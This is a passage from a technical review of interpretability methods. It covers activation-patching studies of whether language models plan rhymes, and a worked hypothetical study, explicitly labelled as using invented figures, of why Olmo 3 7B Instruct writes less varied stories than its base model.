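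They then took two prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched activations from one into the other at every layer of a single token. The table shows how often the completed line rhymed with the word from the other prompt for five of the 14 models they tested.

| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
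| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used information at the newline to produce the rhyme. A probe could also decode the rhyme there in the other large models, but they relied on the last word before the newline instead.

When researchers patched Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time, patching the last word had the greater effect until around layer 30, after which patching the newline did. The effect of patching the newline peaked at 63 percent at layer 33. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 48 to 78 percent, because the researchers used only five pairs of prompts.

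Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. They replaced only the last word's activations, recorded what the five heads added at the newline, and inserted those outputs into a normal run. The rhyme changed in 57 percent of lines, which is about nine tenths of the peak effect. Replacing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

This is strong evidence about where the model stores the rhyme sound, but weaker evidence that it plans. The five heads copy information from the last word to the newline, where a model that improvises could also read it when it chooses a rhyme. Ma and Rui's patching experiment did not test whether the model writes the middle of the line to lead up to the ending.

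### Random directions and the final-token peak

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested how far the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku holds in four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The prompts in the first experiment were four-line poems that stopped just before the last rhyme. At every token, Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for another word.

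In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the intervention had an effect at only one position. In Gemma 2 2B, it raised the probability of "around" from about 0.00000005 to 0.48. Lindsey and colleagues found a similarly sharp peak, but here the effect occurred at the final token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, in six combinations and one token earlier in the seventh. Intervening at the newlines had no effect.

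The final-token peak is weak evidence of where a model commits to a rhyme, because a vector added at that token affects the next word most directly, whatever it represents. Jacopin checked the peak in three combinations by replacing the injected feature with ten random features, and then with ten random directions of the same length. All ten random features in Gemma, nine in Llama 3.2 1B and six in Qwen3 0.6B also promoted their own top words most strongly at the final token.

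The size of the peak was more informative. The best random feature raised its own word to a probability of 0.0000036 in Gemma and 0.0029 in Llama, while the rhyme features reached 0.48 and 0.85. In Qwen, the random feature reached 0.0023 and the rhyme feature 0.009, only about a fourfold difference. The controls therefore left good evidence that particular features can force a word in Gemma and Llama, but removed the evidence that the peak marks a moment of decision. They do not account for the result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because its peak was at the newline, and this general effect would not produce a peak there.

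A large relative increase in a word's probability can still have little effect on what the model writes. One Qwen combination raised the probability 157-fold, but only to 0.0000045, so the model would almost never write the word. The features that Jacopin suppressed were already inactive at the final token, so pushing them below zero added new vectors instead of removing a plan.

### Steering at the start of the line

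When a prompt stops just before the rhyme, the model has no line left to plan. Jacopin therefore also ended the prompts at the newline before the last line, intervened there and let the models write that whole line. This produced 8,640 lines, including unsteered ones for comparison.

The injected word usually appeared immediately. With one of the two Gemma transcoders, 703 of 720 lines began with "around", compared with none without steering. The intervention changed the next word but not the rhyme, as in the typical line "Around the town, she went about."

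A careless measure of success can count lines that only repeat the injected word. In the first count, lines ending in the injected rhyme family rose from 21 to 38 of 720 with steering (p = 0.03), which suggested a small effect on the rhyme. But some of these lines had only repeated "around", the injected word. After excluding lines in which "around" appeared before the last word, Jacopin counted 20 successes without steering and 4 with it. The recount was not part of the original analysis plan.

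These experiments could have missed a plan carried by features that Jacopin did not find. The last test, in Gemma 2 2B, did not use features. It used pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third. Jacopin copied the activations at the newline after the third line from one poem into the other, at every layer, and let the model write the fourth line.

The rhyme changed to match the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching (p = 0.12). The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4 percent. The newline's activations differed between the poems, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, so the newline held some trace of the last word, but the model did not use that trace for its rhyme. Patching a poem with its own activations changed nothing, and patching from a poem with the same rhyme made no significant difference.

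Those controls guard against false positives. Patching the last word of the third line in the same poems would add a positive control, to show that the method can change the rhyme when applied to the right token. It would also test whether Gemma 2 2B stores the rhyme sound at that word, as most of Ma and Rui's models do.

### Why the results differ

The studies use the word "planning" for different findings, and they changed different things.

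| Study | Model | Change | Lines with the intended ending |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word features at the newline | 70% |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3 14B | Sound features at the end of the first line | About 40% |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma 3 27B | All activations at the newline | 67% |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | All activations at the newline | 0.9% |

Model size explains part of the pattern. Jacopin's models are all smaller than Gemma 3 12B, which also failed to use the newline. But Llama 3.1 70B didn't use it either, and Maar and colleagues could steer Gemma 2 9B at the newline, so architecture or training must matter too.

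How researchers find features can also determine the answer. Lindsey and colleagues started from the word "rabbit" and traced its causes backwards, which can find features that are active long before the word appears. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for the open transcoders and instead searched for features that directly promote rhyming words. Such features are likely to act on the next token, so their failure at the newline is weak evidence against a plan. The patching result is stronger evidence because it does not depend on this search.

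Where the prompt ends matters for a similar reason. When Jacopin's prompts stopped at the newline, the next word could still change, and the injected word replaced it. Ma and Rui's prompts already contained the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so a patch could not put a new word at the start of that line.

Maar and colleagues disagree with Hanna and Ameisen about backward planning, partly because the two groups set different thresholds. Maar and colleagues looked for any preparation above chance, without the first line. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the steered line had an advantage over the original while they were still steering the model towards the new rhyme. Both results are possible if a model prepares for its rhyme only in the last few words. The evidence that a model settles on a specific word at the newline and builds a line around it comes mainly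 from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public.

### From a difference between models to a difference in procedure

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B both found a rhyme for "grab it", and the evidence suggests that Haiku planned its rhyme while Gemma improvised. But researchers studied the two models with different tools, and the transcoder used on Haiku, which has 30 million features, may reveal plans that a smaller set of features would miss. Researchers need to run the same test on both models before attributing the difference to the models themselves.

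Ma and Rui tested Gemma 3 12B and 27B. Both models depend heavily on the last word of the first line, but only the 27B model passes rhyme information through the newline. Maar and colleagues also found signs of backward planning when they steered Gemma 3 27B at the newline, so this model is the best open candidate for the kind of planning seen in Claude.

Even so, the newline may not be why Gemma 3 27B rhymes well. The model still rhymed and planned well when Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to either the newline or the last word alone. Its rhyming broke down only when they blocked both. Two models can thus reach the same result in different ways, and finding such a difference does not explain a difference in performance.

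Comparing checkpoints links procedure to performance more closely. Nainani and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B on programming problems that the tuned version could solve. The base model also solved the problems on which the tuned model improvised, but it did worse on those on which the tuned model planned. The base model did plan, but less effectively, so instruction tuning seems to have improved an existing procedure. Patching the planning features from the tuned model into the base model would test whether those features account for the difference.

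Rhyming is also very different from being original. Writing a couplet means satisfying sound and sense at once, which is closer to convergent than to divergent thinking. Planning may even favour an obvious ending, since "rabbit" is a predictable word to follow "carrot". None of the rhyme studies had people rate the couplets for originality. A more relevant experiment would suppress the planned word in many poems, sample new lines and measure whether the endings became more varied and the lines more original at equal quality.

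Researchers studying rhyme also know which word to trace and where they are likely to find it, whereas no single word makes a story original. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that attribution graphs could start from a direction in the activations that represents a broader property of the output. To apply this to creative writing, researchers would first need a direction that represents originality rather than drama or a switch to fiction.

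## A complete study worked through with numbers

This example is a hypothetical study of why Olmo 3 7B writes less varied stories after post-training. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues measured a semantic diversity of 0.54 for the base model and 0.20 for the Instruct version, a gap of 0.34. **Those two scores are real, but every later result of the study is invented for illustration.** Figures from published work appear with their source.

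The Think version also ended at 0.20, but it reasons before it writes, so a patch would alter the reasoning as well as the story. The Instruct version starts the story immediately, which makes it easier to study.

The researcher must name the main measure in advance because other measures give different gaps between the models. On the same stories, lexical diversity was 0.79 for Instruct and 0.23 for the base model, so that measure shows no loss to explain. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier that detects contradictions between stories, and its score fell only from 1.16 to 1.02. The main measure in this study is the mean embedding distance among 16 stories per prompt.

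As in patching between checkpoints, a change that brings Instruct's diversity to D closes (D − 0.20) / 0.34 of the gap to the base model. This is different from D as a share of the base model's score. A change that raises Instruct's diversity to 0.27 brings it to half the base model's score but closes only 21 percent of the gap, because Instruct started at 37 percent of that score. The recovery of over 90 percent in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* is also a share of the fine-tuned model's score, not of the gap. If that patch is the one that raised accuracy from 36.3 to 73.0 percent, it closed 84 to 89 percent of the gap.

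### Step 1: match the randomness

Instruct may write similar stories because its next-token probabilities are more concentrated. The researcher measures this with the entropy of each prediction, in bits:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

Suppose that at a temperature of 0.6 the base model averages 2.4 bits per token and Instruct averages 0.9. Raising Instruct's temperature to 1.4 brings it to 2.4 bits and raises its story diversity from 0.20 to 0.24. Sampling then accounts for 0.04 of the 0.34 gap in diversity, or 12 percent.

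The small gain is plausible because extra randomness can change a story's wording without changing its plot. Writing "harbour" instead of "port" adds entropy but barely changes the story's embedding. When Karouzos and colleagues switched the base model from its recommended sampling settings to the ones they used for every model, its lexical diversity fell by 18 percent on average across tasks and its semantic diversity by 11 percent.

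The temperature goes back to 0.6 for the remaining steps, which keeps this effect separate from the effect of patching.

### Step 2: write down the rivals

Before looking inside the network, the researcher lists other explanations of the gap and decides what would refute each one. In this study, the researcher rejects one of these as a main explanation if its test shrinks the gap by less than a tenth, or 0.034.

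| Rival explanation | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat formatting narrows the stories | Give both models the same plain opening | The gap stays above 0.306 |
| Instruct can vary its stories but needs to be asked | Have it list different ideas before it writes | Its diversity stays below 0.234 |
| The models write stories of different lengths | Compare only the first 300 words | The gap stays above 0.306 |
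| The base model's variety comes from stories that ignore the prompt | Keep only stories that raters find coherent and relevant | The gap stays above 0.306 |
| The embeddings respond to style instead of plot | Have readers sort the stories by plot | Readers find far more plots in the base model's sets |

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on stories that begin "Once upon a time". The tuned models were substantially less diverse whether they wrote directly, brainstormed first, or wrote several stories in one context with an instruction to vary them. This makes the second rival explanation, that the prompt simply didn't ask for variety, unlikely, but the researcher still has to test it on Olmo 3.

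Suppose all five rival explanations fail, though the fourth, story quality, comes closest to succeeding. Removing incoherent and irrelevant stories lowers the base model's diversity to 0.52 and leaves Instruct's at 0.20, so the diversity gap shrinks by 6 percent. Quality explains a little of the gap, and we return to it in step 6.

### Step 3: select on some prompts, confirm on others

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish exploratory patching, which searches for components one at a time, from confirmatory patching, which tests a whole proposed set. The two need different prompts, so the researcher uses 300 of 500 story prompts to select components and keeps the other 200 for confirmation. Prompts on nearly the same subject stay in the same group, since otherwise the confirmation would partly repeat the selection.

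The search takes a lot of computation because measuring diversity requires many stories. If the model has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks, testing each one with 16 stories on 300 prompts takes about 5.1 million stories. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large units. Patching the whole attention part and the whole MLP block in each of the 32 layers takes 64 tests and about 307,000 stories. The researcher can then test single heads in only the most promising layers.

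Picking the components whose outputs differ most between the two models would take less compute, but a large difference need not affect the stories. Guo and colleagues selected sparse features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. Features chosen by the estimated effect of an intervention had larger effects on the new prompts than features chosen by correlation, rank tests or probes.

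Suppose the search yields 18 heads and two MLP blocks. Patching all 20 raises diversity to 0.31 on the selection prompts, closing 32 percent of the gap, and to 0.27 on the confirmation prompts, closing 21 percent. Some drop is normal after a search among many noisy effects, so the study's result is the confirmation figure, 21 percent. If the researcher adjusts the set of components after seeing that figure and retests it on the same 200 prompts, those prompts have become selection prompts, and confirmation requires new ones.

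*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a study of word meaning, split its items into selection and test sets 200 times for each model. This reduces the risk that a result depends on one lucky split. But every split uses the same items, so the repetition can't show that a result holds for other kinds of prompt.

### Step 4: patch the base model's activations into Instruct

Both models process the prompt and the story that Instruct has written so far, which keeps their token positions aligned. At each new token, the researcher replaces the outputs of the 20 components in Instruct with those of the same components in the base model. Instruct then generates the next token, which is added to both models' input.

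On the confirmation prompts, this raises diversity from 0.20 to 0.27. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.12 across the 200 prompts, the standard error of the mean change is 0.0085, and the 95 percent interval for the share is about 16 to 25 percent.

To test whether the choice of components matters, the researcher runs a control with 50 random sets, each with 18 heads and two MLP blocks from similar depths, and scales their changes to the same average size. These sets reach 0.21 on average, which closes 3 percent of the gap, and the best reaches 0.23. If the selected set were another random set, it would rank first among the 51 about 2 percent of the time.

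A share of 21 percent does not mean that 21 percent of the stories changed, because the measure compares pairs. Suppose each story either follows Instruct's usual plot or escapes it. Two usual stories are 0.20 apart, and any pair that includes an escaped story is 0.54 apart. If a fraction p of the stories escapes, then

D = 0.54 − 0.34 × (1 − p)²

D reaches 0.27 when p is 0.11, so the patch may have changed only one story in nine. Alternatively, it may have moved every story slightly further from the others. Both could produce the same average, but a plot of all the pairwise distances can show which happened.

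The patch also doesn't show that training altered these 20 components, because their outputs in the base model depend on its earlier layers as well as on their own weights. *Weight Patching* notes that patching activations finds where information takes effect, which may not be where the weights changed. To test the weights, the researcher can copy only the base model's weights for the 20 components into Instruct. If diversity then rises to only 0.22, most of the patch's effect comes from other parts of the network.

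### Step 5: patch in the other direction

The researcher then puts Instruct's outputs for the same components into the base model, which lowers its diversity from 0.54 to 0.44. This drop of 0.10 is 29 percent of the gap, compared with 21 percent in the first direction.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two patches can give different results. The first tests whether the components are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and the second tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. Suppose the base model writes an unusual plot only when one head introduces it and another maintains it. Restoring only the first head in Instruct would not produce the plot, but disrupting that head in the base model would remove it. If either head were enough on its own, restoring one would produce the plot, and disrupting one would not remove it.

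Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn this into an exact calculation for two prompts in one model. The same arithmetic works for two models on one prompt:

components alone = 0.27 − 0.20 = 0.07

everything else alone = 0.44 − 0.20 = 0.24

interaction = 0.54 − 0.27 − 0.44 + 0.20 = 0.03

The three parts add up to 0.34. The first patch measures the components alone, while the second also includes the interaction, because it removes the components from a network in which everything else still comes from the base model. In this case, the components contribute more when the rest of the network comes from the base model. Neither 21 nor 29 percent is the true share, so a paper should report both. If the two patches' errors are independent and equally large, the interaction has a standard error of about 0.012, so its exact size is uncertain.

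Interactions can be much larger in practice. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Restoring one head raised the score for the correct name by 2.58, but disrupting the same head in a normal run lowered it by only 0.29. In GPT-2 medium, the rank correlation between the heads' restoring and disrupting effects was only 0.15.

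The shares of an effect attributed to different causes may not add up to the total effect. In GPT-2 small, disrupting the 26 heads of a well-studied circuit lowered the score by 4.75, and disrupting the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Disrupting all 144 lowered it by 3.68, much less than the sum of 6.19, because the other heads raised the score when the circuit was intact but lowered it when the circuit was disrupted.

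The story study could show a similar overlap between temperature and patching. Separately, they raise diversity by 0.04 and 0.07, which adds up to 0.11. Suppose the researcher patches Instruct and then adjusts its temperature until its entropy matches the base model's. Diversity rises by only 0.09, to 0.29, because the patch already made the next word less predictable, so part of its effect was the sampling effect from step 1.

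### Step 6: look for damage and test the claim elsewhere

Checks for damage can lead researchers to change their method. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* worked with quarter blocks because removing a whole MLP block damaged the text too much.

For the story study, the researcher has people rate the stories, measures the stories' perplexity with a separate model, and asks the Instruct model trivia questions with and without the patch. The second creativity task is the Alternative Uses Test (AUT). The second model family could be Llama 3.1 8B and its base model. Olmo's heads have no counterparts in Llama, so the researcher repeats the whole selection procedure with new prompts.

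The invented results below include a success and two different failures. All three have the same headline diversity.

| Check | Instruct | Patch works | Patch breaks some text | Effect is narrow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Story diversity | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Diversity among coherent stories | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Incoherent stories | 1% | 2% | 7% | 2% |
| Mean perplexity | 9 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
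| Trivia accuracy | 55% | 54% | 47% | 54% |
| Usable ideas in 16 AUT answers | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of gap closed in second family, coherent stories only | – | 18% | 1% | 2% |

In the first failure, the patch occasionally produces nonsense. One broken story in 16 is enough. If it lies 0.76 from the other 15, which remain 0.20 apart, the average is

(105 × 0.20 + 15 × 0.76) / 120 = 0.27

The gain disappears once the researcher removes incoherent stories. The incoherence would barely change median perplexity, because 15 of the 16 stories are normal. The mean and the worst cases are more informative.

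In the second failure, the stories are more varied and just as coherent, but the AUT answers do not change and the procedure finds no comparable set in the second model family. The finding then holds only for stories by Olmo 3 7B and is not evidence about divergent thinking in general. If the AUT answers had improved and only the replication in the second family had failed, the effect would be general across tasks but might be specific to Olmo.

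Lower trivia accuracy is harder to interpret than lower coherence. It might mean that the intervention damaged the model, or that the same components affect both stories and facts, as the ablation results for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B suggest. If intervening on random sets of the same number of components reduces accuracy equally, damage is the better explanation.

A null result in the second family also supports only a limited claim. If the 95 percent interval runs from −3 to 7 percent, the researcher can rule out a share above 7 percent for the set the procedure found, but another set might still have a larger share. Jacopin was similarly careful about rhyme planning, reporting that the tests did not recover the newline effect, not that they refuted it.

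### More than one set of components may fit

Even a study that passes every check has not shown that its 20 components are the only set that would pass. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one compatible with the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretability methods produce identifiable explanations, using networks small enough to search completely.

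One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways, for example by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The researchers tested possible circuits, meaning parts of the network that connect inputs to outputs, and found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 interpretations as a sequence of logical steps.

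They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when they altered those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The causal tests therefore did not determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it ran.

The ambiguity was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

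None of these networks was a transformer, and the problem may take another form in language models. But the story study's test is much easier to pass. The circuits of Méloux and colleagues had to reproduce a network's output perfectly, while the 20 components only have to close a fifth of a gap, so many other sets of components might pass too.

The researcher can look for such sets by repeating the selection with different prompts. Suppose a second search finds 20 components that together also raise diversity to 0.27, but only eight of them were in the first set. The researcher can then patch all 32 components together. If diversity reaches only 0.28, the two sets are largely alternative ways of making the same change, whereas if it reaches 0.34, they make mostly separate contributions.

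A developer who only wants more varied stories can use either set. But someone who claims that Instruct's stories are alike because of 20 particular heads and blocks needs evidence against the alternatives, such as a correct prediction that follows only if the first set is responsible. For example, the first set might have its whole effect during the opening sentence and the second set later on.

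### What each result would permit one to say

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. An intervention that changes a behaviour also doesn't show that the researcher has found its only mechanism. The table applies these distinctions to the story study, assuming the patch passes the checks in step 6. Only the first row contains measured results.

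| Result | Permitted claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model 0.54, Instruct 0.20 | Instruct's stories vary less in meaning on these prompts | A particular part of the network is responsible |
| Instruct reaches 0.24 at matched entropy | Matching randomness closes 12% of the gap | The other 88% has a single cause |
| The 20 components' outputs differ between the models | These outputs are associated with the difference in diversity | The components help to cause it |
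| Base activations raise Instruct to 0.27, random sets to 0.21 | These activations increase diversity on new prompts, and the choice of components matters | Training changed the weights of these components |
| Instruct's activations lower the base model to 0.44 | The base model's diversity partly depends on these components' usual outputs | The components have a fixed share of 29% |
| Coherence, perplexity and trivia accuracy hold steady | Broken text does not explain the gain | The stories are more original |
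| AUT answers improve, and the procedure works in a second family | The effect extends to two tasks in Olmo, and the procedure finds components that affect stories in two families | The effect holds for all creative work or all models |
| A second set of components also reaches 0.27 | At least two sets can produce the gain | Either set is the only mechanism |
| One story changes when the researcher repeats it with the same random draws and the patch | The patch would have changed that story | It would change other stories in the same way |
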